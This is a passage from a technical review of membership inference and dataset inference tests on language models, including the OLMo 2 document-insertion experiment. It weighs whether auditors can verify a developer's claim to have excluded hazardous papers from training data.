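| RMIA | The target's loss, a few reference models and many other texts | Difficulty, relative to other texts |
| LiRA | The target's loss and up to 128 or so reference models, about half trained on the document | Difficulty, and variation between training runs |
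| N-gram coverage | 50 to 100 generated continuations | Nothing |

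## How well single-document tests work on language models

Several early papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 on large language models, according to the review of earlier work in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. Later researchers traced much of that success to the choice of documents, and AUCs fell sharply when the documents were chosen more carefully.

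### Old articles against new ones

Testers who have no list of a model's training data often sort documents by date instead. Shi, Ajith and colleagues, who proposed Min-K%, used this approach in 2023 to build a benchmark called WikiMIA. It treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members, because developers commonly train on Wikipedia, and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members, because the models under test are older than that.

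Articles from the two periods also differ in subject and style. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2025) trained a simple classifier on the words of the articles alone. This kind of classifier, called a blind baseline, never queries a language model, so it can't pick up any trace of training. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the members, far more than the best membership test proposed on WikiMIA. Where a blind baseline does well, a membership test's good score may have nothing to do with membership.

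Hallinan and colleagues found the same weakness in the text-only coverage test when they compared old and new versions of the same articles. An auditor who set a threshold using old and new documents would tend to conclude that a developer had excluded recent papers and trained on old ones, regardless of what was in the training data.

### Members and non-members from one source

Duan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using the Pile, a public collection of text whose makers had set aside a small portion for testing. The makers of the open Pythia models trained them on the rest. The team drew members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion of the same source, cut each text to at most 200 words, and ran five tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters. These are some of the AUCs for the largest model:

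| Source | Loss | zlib | Min-K% | Neighbours | Reference ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.497 | 0.559 |
| arXiv (scientific preprints) | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.530 | 0.519 | 0.555 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.514 | 0.582 |
| GitHub (mostly computer code) | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.660 | 0.559 |
| The whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.521 | 0.511 | 0.558 |

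The biomedical papers are the closest match to what an auditor of a hazard filter would check, and four of the five tests performed close to chance on them. The reference ratio did a little better, though the team had to try several reference models to find one that helped. Tests worked slightly better on larger models and slightly worse on models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that language models train on a great deal of text, and on each piece only about once. To examine the effect of quantity, the team tested copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in training, always taking the members from the most recent 100 training steps so that no model had had longer than another to forget them. The AUC rose during the first few thousand steps and then fell gradually as the models trained on more text. To examine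 the effect of repetition, the team used existing models that had been trained for different numbers of passes over their data. The tests improved roughly in line with the number of passes.

The second explanation is that non-members often share much of their wording with the training data. In the average PubMed Central paper that Pythia had not trained on, 41.0% of the seven-word sequences appeared in the training data. The figure was 39.3% for arXiv and 76.9% for GitHub. A model can predict such a document easily because so many of its phrases also appear in the training data. When the team kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the tests distinguished them from members more easily.

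Some of the improvement on low-overlap documents may come from the filter itself. Wang and colleagues point out that removing non-members because they overlap with the training data, without treating members the same way, can make the two groups different. In their example, two rare documents duplicate each other. If both fall into the training portion, deduplication removes one of them, but if both fall into the test portion, both stay, because the filter compares test documents only with training documents. Another team's blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some of the splits that Duan and colleagues released. GitHub also fits the overlap explanation poorly, since its non-members overlap the most and yet most of the tests work best there.

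### Thousands of reference models

All five of those tests take little compute, so a more compute-intensive one might find much more. Hayes and colleagues tried LiRA with thousands of reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

The models in the main comparison followed a common recipe, with 20 training tokens per parameter and a single pass over the data. The AUC was 0.592 for the smallest model and peaked at 0.699 for one with 85 million parameters. It was only 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at about a billion, with a partial recovery at sizes in between. LiRA beat guessing, which shows that one pass leaves a trace and that the earlier tests failed partly because they used less compute. But an auditor of a commercial model can't train reference models like the ones used here, and even with them the AUC stayed below 0.7.

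The team got an AUC above 0.7 only by departing from normal training. A 44-million-parameter model trained for one pass through a dataset gave an AUC of 0.620. Training the same architecture for two passes through half of the dataset, which kept the total amount of training the same, raised the AUC to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Another model of that size, in a separate experiment, had reached 0.678 after one pass. The team attributes the difference between the two single-pass results to variation between runs and to different learning rates (how far each batch moves the parameters). An auditor who borrowed an error rate from a published experiment could be off by that much because of such differences in training, even before accounting for the document itself.

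Hayes and colleagues also measured how often the verdict on a single document changes between training runs. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same half a million or so documents, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the batches. The overall AUC varied little between runs, averaging 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007. But at a false positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with about half of the 127 models leading to "member" and the rest to "non-member". Including members with splits as uneven as roughly 72 to 28 raises the share to 39.8%.

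Only 0.03% of non-members got coin-flip verdicts, which is unsurprising because the team had set the threshold to classify 98% of non-members correctly. An honest developer can therefore expect a "non-member" verdict that would stay the same if the model were retrained. But an auditor who sees one verdict from one model can't distinguish this from the same verdict on a leaked paper that the test happened to misclassify.

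Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how vulnerable a document was to LiRA and whether a model could complete it from its opening words. A model's failure to recite a paper may therefore add little support to a negative verdict. The documents that LiRA caught most easily tended to be longer, which is mildly encouraging for testing scientific papers.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Two benchmarks from this year try to remove the differences that spoiled WikiMIA. Wang and colleagues rely on the fact that developers shuffle training data, so the documents used up to a given point in training and those still to come are both random samples of the whole. The team took copies of the Pythia models saved more than 95% of the way through the first pass, and treated earlier documents as members and later ones as non-members. Their blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505, close to chance,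 so the text alone did not distinguish members from non-members.

Six tests, including loss, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on five models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None was significantly above 0.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, the tests detected between 0.6% and 1.6% of members on the largest model, compared with 1% for guessing.

This is strong evidence that the tests are weak, but with a standard error of about 0.013, a true AUC of 0.53 could easily go unnoticed. The benchmark also leaves out LiRA, because it takes too much computation, and scores that use reference models, which did best in most of Duan and colleagues' comparisons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may still work on particular kinds of text, such as code.

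*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher numbers. The team used OLMo 2, a family of models whose makers published the training data for every stage, from pretraining to the final fine-tuning. For each of nine kinds of text, they found non-members from the same source and kept a candidate only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences occurred anywhere in the training corpus. They then searched for a set of members that matched the non-members in vocabulary, length and, where possible, date. A blind classifier averaged 0.50. The overlap filter was so strict that the team had to drop the arXiv papers in the pretraining data, because no candidate non-member passed.

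Where OLMo 2's developers had selected documents by quality score, the team took members from just above the cut-off and non-members from just below it. An auditor could do the same with a hazard filter, which also uses a cut-off. Documents removed for scoring slightly too high on hazard would make good non-members to compare with documents that barely passed. The auditor would need the developer's scores and would have to trust them.

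Two of the 18 tests tied for the best average AUC, at 0.68. One was zlib, which is among the oldest and simplest tests. It scored 0.59 on pretraining text, 0.78 on text from the middle stage of training and 0.67 on text from the last stage. Shi, Xiang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the type of data, because curated mathematics, such as a well-known set of school word problems, was far easier to detect than anything else. Scores generally improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off at 32 billion, though zlib's average still rose from 0.70 to 0.72. The main findings also held for the newer OLMo 3 models and two unrelated model families.

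The gap between 0.59 here and about 0.5 in *CheckMIABench* may come partly from the larger models and partly from the overlap filter. The filter removes non-members that share passages with the training corpus, but it keeps members that share passages with the rest of the corpus. A member might then score highly because other web pages quote it. A blind classifier that only counts words would not detect this, since it has no information about which texts have copies elsewhere. This explanation is a guess, but Wang and colleagues criticise the same asymmetry in the earlier benchmark.

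In OLMo-Detect, the tests that learn from labelled members and non-members got worse when they were trained on one kind of text and applied to another. An auditor would be making the same kind of switch by training such a test on ordinary biology and applying it to virology. The OLMo-Detect team also built a version of the benchmark with deliberately mismatched members and non-members. This moved the AUCs of the tests that need no labels by as much as 0.42, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

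### The newest detectors

Researchers continue to propose better scores. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduces one that corrects the loss for the model's uncertainty at each position and counts only the first appearance of each token. A low loss then counts for more where the model had many plausible continuations. On WikiMIA, the score's average AUC was 0.696, compared with 0.679 for the best competing method. On a benchmark of old and new posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, it was 0.628, compared with 0.593.

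Both benchmarks separate members from non-members by date, and the largest gains Ke and colleagues highlight are on these benchmarks. At a false positive rate of 5%, the new score detected 22.0% of WikiMIA's members on average, while the blind classifier, which had no access to any model, detected 94.7%. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from detecting whether a document was in the training data.

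Ke and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which date differences couldn't distort the results. They took 111 Wikipedia articles too recent to be in the training data of an older model, GPT-Neo, and trained the model on a random 56 of them for 16 passes. After four passes, the new score detected 18 percentage points more of the 56 articles than loss alone did at a 5% false positive rate (ten articles, with a confidence interval of 5 to 32 points). The correction seems to help on a random split when a model has trained on the text several times, which differs from the case of a paper that slipped through a filter once.

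*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) addresses the case in which an auditor has a single finished model and can't train others. It replaces LiRA's reference models with images similar to the one under test, and recovers much of the lost performance. The experiments use image classifiers, so we don't yet know whether the method works on text. One difficulty the paper describes would probably apply to text too. Training on an item also affects how the model responds to anything too similar to it, so comparing the two hides the trace of training. A light paraphrase of the virology paper might be too similar, while a different virology paper might not be similar enough to show how hard the first one is to predict.

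### Why an AUC of 0.68 is worth so little

An AUC of 0.68 is worse for an auditor than it may look. The AUC averages a test's detection rate over all false positive rates, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. A test could therefore detect no members at those strict thresholds and lose at most 0.01 from its AUC.

AUC can therefore improve without better detection at the low false positive rates that matter. In the experiment with half the dataset, the second pass raised the AUC from 0.628 to 0.744, but Hayes and colleagues found no significant gain in power at low false positive rates, and the attack did slightly worse at the very lowest rates. The ranking of tests can also depend on the measure. In the WikiMIA results of Ke and colleagues, Min-K% has a higher average AUC than zlib (0.676 against 0.661), but zlib detects more members at a 5% false positive rate.

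The next table converts some of the AUCs above into rates an auditor could use. It assumes, as in the earlier calculation, that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. The middle column is for someone who wants to accuse a developer and will tolerate 1% false alarms. The last column is for someone who wants to confirm an exclusion claim and will tolerate missing 5% of members.

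| AUC | Power at 1% false positives | Non-members flagged if the test may miss only 5% of members |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.559 (Pythia, biomedical papers, reference ratio) | 1.7% | 92% |
| 0.59 (OLMo 2, pretraining text, zlib) | 2.3% | 91% |
| 0.68 (OLMo 2, all text, zlib) | 4.8% | 84% |
| 0.699 (LiRA, best result after one pass) | 5.6% | 82% |
| 0.797 (LiRA, after ten passes) | 12% | 68% |

Tests can perform worse on real scores than the bell curves suggest, as happened with the scores from Banaei and colleagues. Even if the scores followed bell curves exactly, an auditor using zlib on OLMo 2's pretraining text would fail to clear 90% of honest developers, compared with 95% for a test that flagged a random 95% of documents.

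### Text that a model has met many times

These tests perform near chance on ordinary text that a model trained on once, but repetition makes training much easier to detect. Duan and colleagues saw detection improve steadily with the number of passes, and a second pass raised LiRA's AUC by more than 0.1. In the GPT-Neo experiment, the average loss on the 56 training articles and the 55 held-out ones differed by 0.040 before any training, purely by chance. That is already about twice the average effect of 0.02 that Banaei and colleagues measured for documents seen once. The gap grew to 0.94 after eight passes and 2.6 after sixteen, though training on only 56 articles immediately before the test surely exaggerates the effect.

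The number of times a model trains on a hazardous document depends partly on the filter. Suppose a notorious virology paper exists on the web in twelve versions, with formatting different enough to get past deduplication. If the developer doesn't filter, or the filter misses every version, the model trains on the paper twelve times and an auditor has a reasonable chance of noticing. If the filter catches eleven versions, the model trains on the paper only once, but the developer's claim to have kept hazardous documents out is still false. As a filter improves, a larger share of the documents it misses will be ones the model trained on only once, which single-document tests are least able to detect.

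## What training on a document once leaves behind: the OLMo 2 insertion experiment

A membership test can fail because training left no trace of the document, or because it left one that the test can't detect. To tell which, a researcher has to know how the same model would have turned out without the document. Banaei and colleagues, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, found a way to approximate this, and many of the detection rates used so far come from their experiment.

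### Two runs that differ in a few documents

The experiment uses OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) with about a billion parameters. AI2 trained it on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. During mid-training the learning rate falls steadily to zero, so later batches change the parameters less than earlier ones. AI2 released the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints). A random seed fixes the order of the data, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat mid-training batch for batch.

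The team started from the checkpoint that AI2 saved just before mid-training. They trained on the same data as AI2 in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of the chunks with their own documents. The model from AI2's run is therefore the counterfactual, the model the team would have had without those documents.

The documents came in 7,814 pairs, nearly all real text from arXiv, Wikipedia and StackExchange. The two documents in each pair came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally predictable to the model before mid-training. The team inserted one of the two at random, so the inserted documents (members) and those left out (non-members) differ only by chance.

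Most of the results are based on 4,832 pairs in which the model trained on the inserted document once. The team searched all of AI2's released training data for these documents and replaced any document that shared 40 or more consecutive words with it. The training data could still contain paraphrases or shorter quotations of the documents they kept.

For each document, the team computed a gain, which is the reference ratio with AI2's run as the reference model. They then subtracted the gain of the partner they had held out:

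trace = gain of the inserted document − gain of its held-out partner

Two of the inserted documents were in the training data but could not have affected the model. AI2's training code skips chunks that contain long repetitive strings, and it skipped the only chunk of each document.

### A consistent shift that rarely identifies a document

Training on a document once left an average trace of 0.0221 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). This makes a typical token about 2% more probable, for example 0.102 instead of 0.100. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. If insertion had no effect, each trace would be as likely to be negative as positive, and the observed average would be 40 standard deviations from the average expected by chance.

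The trace varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than its average, so many members score below many non-members. This overlap is why the test can have an AUC of 0.767 but a power of only 3.8% at a 1% false positive rate.

The 85.4% figure suggests a test that suits an exclusion claim better than a strict threshold does. An auditor takes one well-matched document known to be a non-member and checks whether the suspect document gains less. It does for 14.6% of members and, by symmetry, for half of non-members. The likelihood ratio is 0.146/0.5, or 0.29, so a pass lowers a 10% suspicion that the document was in the training data to about 3%. But half of honest developers would fail the test, and the calculation assumes that the auditor's reference model is the exact counterfactual, meaning the same model trained without the document.

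It also averages over different kinds of document. StackExchange posts and arXiv papers had similar average traces, 0.0251 and 0.0232, but the AUC was 0.962 for the posts and only 0.718 for the papers, whose scores varied more. The best method for single exposures detected 31.4% of members overall but only 12.5% of full arXiv papers. A virology paper is much more like an arXiv paper than a forum post, and at that detection rate, a negative result lowers a 10% probability that the paper was in the training data only to 8.9%.

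Scoring more of a paper improves detection, but with little gain beyond the first 4,096 tokens. For papers at least that long, the AUC rose from 0.587 when the team scored only the first 16 tokens to 0.726 when they scored the first 4,096, and scoring the rest added almost nothing. By then, most of the remaining uncertainty came from differences between documents, which scoring more tokens doesn't reduce.

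The trace was also weaker when the tested text was in a different format from the training text. The team inserted some papers as LaTeX, the source code many scientists use to typeset their articles, and then scored both that source and text extracted from the PDF. The trace on the PDF text was about 35% as large as the trace on the source, with a confidence interval of 10% to 53%. An auditor who tests a published PDF when the developer trained on another version of the paper may be looking for a third of an already small effect.

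Scores that use no reference model barely distinguished members from non-members. The AUC was 0.519 for loss, 0.517 for zlib, 0.527 for Min-K%, 0.559 for Min-K%++ and 0.566 for surprise, the best of these scores. None detected more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. In OLMo-Detect, Shi and colleagues reported higher averages, including 0.66 for Min-K%, but they had not matched members and non-members for predictability. Banaei and colleagues think that these scores mostly measure predictability, which would explain why they perform so poorly after matching.

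### Papers that gained without being inserted

For arXiv papers, the shift in held-out documents that complicated the choice of thresholds was nearly twice as large as the trace. Papers the team never inserted gained 0.0421 nats per token on average, while the trace was 0.0232. An inserted arXiv paper therefore gained about 0.065 in total, and most of that gain did not come from training on that paper.

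Banaei and colleagues call this spillover. Its likely cause is the other inserted text, most of which came from arXiv. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained only 0.0107. Edited Wikipedia pages gained less than new ones despite receiving more inserted text, so quantity alone doesn't explain the pattern. Some of the shift may also come from differences in hardware and software, because the team trained on 16 GPUs while AI2 used 256 with different settings.

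Spillover can produce errors in both directions. When the team compared held-out StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that neither run had trained on, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would not have helped, since all of them had gained from the same spillover.

An auditor checking an exclusion claim could make the opposite error. An inserted StackExchange post gained about 0.032 on average (0.0066 from spillover and 0.0251 from insertion), less than the 0.042 for an arXiv paper that was never inserted. If the auditor used arXiv papers as the known non-members, the leaked posts would look more thoroughly excluded than the papers that really were. An auditor who compares a leaked virology paper with ordinary biology risks the same mistake.

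Spillover also accounts for much of the noise in the single-document results. Two of AI2's own runs with different seeds differed by a standard deviation of 0.0075 on documents that neither trained on. Between the re-run and AI2's run, the standard deviation on the held-out partners was 0.0286. Most of that noise would presumably have disappeared if the re-run and AI2's run had differed in just one document. But an auditor's reference model would differ from the target in far more than one document, so the noisier case is more realistic.

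### How many documents it takes

Although the trace of one document is usually lost in the noise, the noise partly cancels when an auditor averages over many documents. The number of matched pairs needed depends on d, the average trace divided by its standard deviation, which is 0.71 here:

pairs = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

The value 1.645 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. The result is 12.3, so 13 pairs are enough. When the team repeatedly drew 13 pairs at random from their data, the test detected the insertion 81% of the time.

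Power of 80% is rather low for an exclusion claim, because the test would miss one in five collections that the developer had trained on. Replacing 0.842 with another 1.645 raises the power to 95% but requires 22 pairs. A negative result would then reduce a 10% suspicion that the developer trained on the collection to about 0.6%, far lower than is possible with any test of a single document seen once in training. This holds only if the developer trained on all of the collection or none of it, and if the non-members match the collection's documents.

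It also depends on the reference model. Banaei and colleagues compared AI2's run with two references that an outsider might have. One was another official run on the same data in a different order, which stands in for a model that an outsider retrains from the published recipe. The other was the checkpoint AI2 saved before mid-training began. In the next table, "refined power" means power when scores are scaled for noise and each source has its own threshold. Both power columns assume a 1% false positive rate.

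| Reference model | AUC | Power | Refined power | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI2's run with the same seed | 0.767 | 3.8% | 31.4% | 13 |
| Run with a different seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 20.2% | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 87 |

The run with a different seed is almost as good a reference as the exact counterfactual, so an auditor doesn't need to reproduce the order of the data. But that run used the same training data apart from the insertions, so for a commercial model the developer would have to train the reference model or supply the data for it.

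An older checkpoint is easier to get, but the test would then need more than six times as many pairs. The test would also reveal only documents that the model first trained on after that checkpoint, because both models would have trained on any paper that leaked into pretraining.

### Repeated copies

The team inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times. The average trace grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, and the share of papers detected also grew. The last column shows the likelihood ratios calculated from these detection rates, using the same method as before.

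| Copies | Average trace (nats per token) | Power at 1% false positives | 10% suspicion falls to |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% | 6.2% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% | 2.3% |

The test begins to detect most of the papers somewhere between four and eight copies. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough, because with so few pairs one or two held-out papers determine the threshold. The average trace rose to 0.3281 at 16 copies and 0.7258 at 32, with no sign of levelling off. Spacing made little difference to the average trace, which was 0.0757 for four copies packed into 1% of the run and 0.0802 for four spread across it.

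The experiment used exact copies, but copies of a paper on the web often differ in format. The result for LaTeX and PDF text suggests that training on eight copies in different formats would leave a weaker trace of any one version than training on eight identical copies.

Earlier exposure also makes a text easier to detect. The team inserted some Wikipedia pages that AI2 had already trained on, and compared them with similar pages that had not received the extra exposure. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 36.5% of the inserted pages, compared with 8.5% and 12.7% of pages in two groups new to the model.

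### What later training erases

The team scored the inserted documents on checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates over mid-training's 23,852 updates. Before a document's insertion, its average trace was within about 0.001 of zero. The trace then jumped, and shrank as the model partly forgot the document during further training. Even so, at the end of mid-training, documents inserted early were about as detectable as those inserted late.

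Documents inserted before update 4,000 had an average peak of 0.0843 and kept 21% of it to the end of training. Documents inserted after update 20,000 had a peak of only 0.0217, because the learning rate had fallen by then, but kept 82%. Multiplying each peak by the share that remained gives about 0.018 in both cases. The early documents had a larger effect at first but more time to fade, and with this learning-rate schedule the two differences happened to cancel. The peaks probably faded by more than these figures show, since the first checkpoint after an insertion came 495 updates later on average, when some of the effect had already gone.

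The timing would matter under a different learning-rate schedule. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that with a fixed learning rate, the documents a model was fine-tuned on last were the easiest to detect. When the learning rate instead fell along a curve towards zero, detectability rose for a while and then dropped sharply, because the final updates were too small to change the model much. An auditor who uses known members from one part of training to estimate a test's power to detect a leak in another part would need to know the schedule.

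### What survives post-training

Most people only have access to a commercial model after post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. The team put both their re-run and AI2's run through AI2's full post-training recipe. The recipe is fine-tuning on example conversations, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, mainly mathematics.

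The average trace fell to 70% of its earlier size after training on the example conversations, then recovered to 90% after training on the paired answers. At the step that corresponds to AI2's released assistant, it was 89%. The AUC fell further, from 0.767 to 0.697, because the traces varied more from document to document. Post-training also changed which documents were easy to detect. The correlation between a pair's trace before and after the whole recipe was only 0.32.

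Post-training lowered the AUC most for the documents that had been easiest to detect. The AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while the AUC for arXiv papers rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737, so post-training doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to detecting scientific papers. But both models went through identical post-training, and an auditor whose reference model was post-trained differently would also have to account for that difference.

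### From one stage to a whole training run

The experiment covers one small model and one late stage of its training. The team placed every inserted document at the start of a 4,096-token training window and scored it in the same position. Ordinary training documents can begin partway through a window, after unrelated text, so a real leak might be harder to detect. The team chose only the reference ratio in advance. They later added the noise scaling, the separate thresholds, and the analyses of pooling, forgetting and post-training, which makes those results more tentative.

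Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, used a similar design for pretraining itself. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens and compared it with AI2's model, which was trained on data in the same order. Altered data for ten experiments made up 1.8% of the tokens. A plain loss test did not detect ordinary dialogues that the model had trained on once. When the team inserted whole batches of new text, the loss on that text fell sharply, then rose back to the level of the model that had never trained on it.

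Their tests found no sign that the ten experiments affected one another, but those experiments dealt with largely unrelated material, so this result need not conflict with the spillover in mid-training. When Bordt and Pawelczyk trained on the answers to one set of science questions, accuracy on a related set rose by 6.2 percentage points, so related texts did interact.

They also removed every exact occurrence of 1,000 passages that AI2's model could complete from memory. The retrained model still completed 74.4% of them word for word. Many of the passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which a model can learn from near-copies. So an auditor can't treat a correct recitation as proof that the exact text was in the training data.

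The size of the training corpus also matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages at random into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models memorised a text less well when the corpus was larger. In further runs that varied when texts were inserted, models could forget those that did not appear again later in training. OpenAI gives a figure of more than 10 trillion tokens for GPT-6 Astra, over twenty times the larger of these corpora, so a paper that leaked once would make up a far smaller share of the data. Model size may partly offset this, since Bordt and Pawelczyk found that inserted data generally had stronger effects on larger models.

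## Testing a whole collection: dataset inference

In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues could rarely detect the trace of one document, but pooling 13 matched pairs was enough to detect the insertion as a whole. Dataset inference applies the same pooling to collections that nobody inserted on purpose. An auditor scores many documents from the collection and many comparable documents that the developer can't have trained on, then tests whether the two groups' scores differ.

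### Why weak signals add up

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) scored passages of arXiv papers with a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters and got an AUC of 0.528. If each training passage is paired with a passage the model wasn't trained on, the training passage would therefore score higher in about 53 of 100 pairs. Chance alone would give about 50, give or take 5, so 100 pairs are too few to show a difference. In 2,000 pairs, the training passage would score higher about 1,056 times, compared with 1,000, give or take 22, by chance. More pairs help because the surplus over chance grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the noise grows only with its square root.

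The formula from the OLMo 2 experiment turns this into a sample size. It needs d, the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, d depends only on the AUC:

d = Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(0.528) is about 0.07. The next table applies this to several AUCs measured on single texts and gives the number of pairs needed for 80% power at a 5% false positive rate.

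| AUC for one text | Pairs needed |
|---|---:|
| 0.506 (Pythia, biomedical papers, loss) | about 27,000 |
| 0.528 (Pythia, passages of arXiv papers, several scores combined) | about 1,250 |
| 0.559 (Pythia, biomedical papers, reference ratio) | about 280 |
| 0.68 (OLMo 2, all text, zlib) | about 30 |

These figures are for independent texts. Passages from the same paper share a topic and a style, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten passages from different papers.

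Puerto and colleagues measured how much pooling helps in practice. For arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.501 for single sentences, 0.697 for whole papers and 0.943 for collections of 500 papers. Collections of the same size from other sources scored much lower, at 0.637 for biomedical abstracts, 0.55 for general web pages and 0.497 for code. Pooling can't help if the score for a single passage carries no information, and Puerto and colleagues suggest a passage-level AUC of 0.51 as the minimum. The results also varied considerably between random seeds. Because the Pile has only about 4,800 arXiv papers that Pythia was not trained on, the team had to reuse papers across its 1,000 non-member collections.

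Averaging doesn't cancel a systematic difference between the two groups, such as the spillover in the OLMo 2 experiment. If the suspect passages win 52.8% of the time only because their subject is easier to predict, a test on 2,000 pairs will detect that difference too.

### The procedure

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard procedure. Its running example is an author who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book. A trusted arbiter who can obtain the model's loss on any text runs the test.

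The author gives the arbiter two sets of passages. The suspect set comes from the published book. The held-out set is comparable writing that the developer can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The arbiter randomly splits each set into halves, A and B.

The arbiter then runs the A halves through the model and computes 52 scores for every passage. They include loss, zlib, Min-K% and comparisons with reference models. Others measure how much the loss changes when the arbiter adds typos, deletes words, swaps in synonyms or alters capitalization. Many are slight variants of one another. The arbiter uses so many because no single score worked on every kind of text in the Pile. For example, swapping in synonyms gave a high AUC on philosophy papers but an AUC below 0.5 on biomedical abstracts.

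Next, the arbiter labels the suspect passages 0 and the held-out passages 1, and fits a linear model that predicts the label from the scores:

predicted label = constant + w₁ × score₁ + … + w₅₂ × score₅₂

Fitting gives more weight to the scores that separate the two sets for this kind of text. But with 52 weights to adjust, the linear model will find some difference between almost any two sets of passages, even if the developer trained on neither. The arbiter therefore freezes the weights and applies them to the B halves, which were not used in the fitting. The arbiter then compares the two B halves' average predicted labels with a t-test. The null hypothesis is that the developer did not train on the suspect set, and the arbiter rejects it if the suspect passages' average is significantly closer to 0.

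Maini and colleagues repeat all this with ten random splits and combine the ten p-values:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

The combined p-value can't be smaller than the largest of the ten. If all ten splits give p = 0.05, the combined value is 0.40, which is far from significant. This protects developers from an accusation based on one split that gave a low p-value by chance, but it also means that one split with a high p-value by chance can hide a real leak.

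### Results on the Pile

Maini and colleagues tested the procedure on the largest Pythia model, with 1,000 texts on each side. The p-values were below 0.1 for all 20 sources in the Pile, and often 10⁻³⁰ or less. For more than half of the sources, about 100 texts were enough. Detection was harder for smaller models and for models trained on deduplicated data.

To look for false positives, the team compared two groups of texts that Pythia had not been trained on. The p-value stayed above 0.1 for every source. This is limited evidence of a low false positive rate, since a test that wrongly flagged 10% of developers would still pass 20 such checks about 12% of the time. The comparisons also used only 500 texts per group, and smaller samples make differences harder to detect.

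The 20 detections matter more for an exclusion claim. If they were independent trials, we could be 95% confident that the test misses fewer than 14% of fully used collections. A negative result would then lower a 10% probability that a collection was fully used to below 2%.

That estimate holds only for conditions like those in the experiment, where the model had trained on the whole suspect set and the held-out texts came from the same random split of the same source. It also depends on the scores used. Puerto and colleagues adapted the procedure with ten scores, none of which used a reference model, and got near-chance results on web pages and code with the same model family and corpus as the experiment. An auditor therefore can't assume that one version of dataset inference has the same miss rate as another.

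Maini and colleagues state three assumptions. The suspect and held-out texts must come from the same distribution, as if both were random samples from one source. The held-out texts must be private, so that none could have been in the training data. The arbiter needs the model's loss on each text.

### Drafts, published text and Leo Osborne

Zhang and colleagues doubt that drafts can meet these conditions. A finished article is usually more polished and complete than its drafts, and polished prose may be easier for a model to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it.

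Publication causes a deeper problem, because a model can learn about a published text from what other people write about it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have published "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone", using a first name and surname about as common in Britain as Harry and Potter. A version of the book with the name changed throughout would be an ideal held-out text, because only chance decided which version was published. But even if a developer removed every excerpt of the novels from its training data, the model would still learn about Harry Potter from encyclopedia articles, reviews, news stories and fan pages. No such pages exist about Leo Osborne, so the model would almost certainly predict the published version better.

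The developer in this example truthfully says it excluded the books, but the test indicates that it trained on them. To find the real false positive rate, someone would have to rewrite every page that the novels influenced to include Leo Osborne, then retrain the model. The same error could easily occur with a virology paper that caused a public controversy. Newspapers, ethics journals and policy reports would have repeated its title, strain names and main findings, and a good hazard filter would leave most of that coverage in the corpus because it is harmless.

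Puerto and colleagues tested a small model fine-tuned on question-answering datasets and reached an AUC of 0.99 with sets of 20 questions. They present this as a counterexample to the claim that membership tests can't prove that a model was trained on particular data. But they knew which questions the model had been trained on and could compare them with unused questions from the same pool. Zhang and colleagues accept that tests can work under those conditions.

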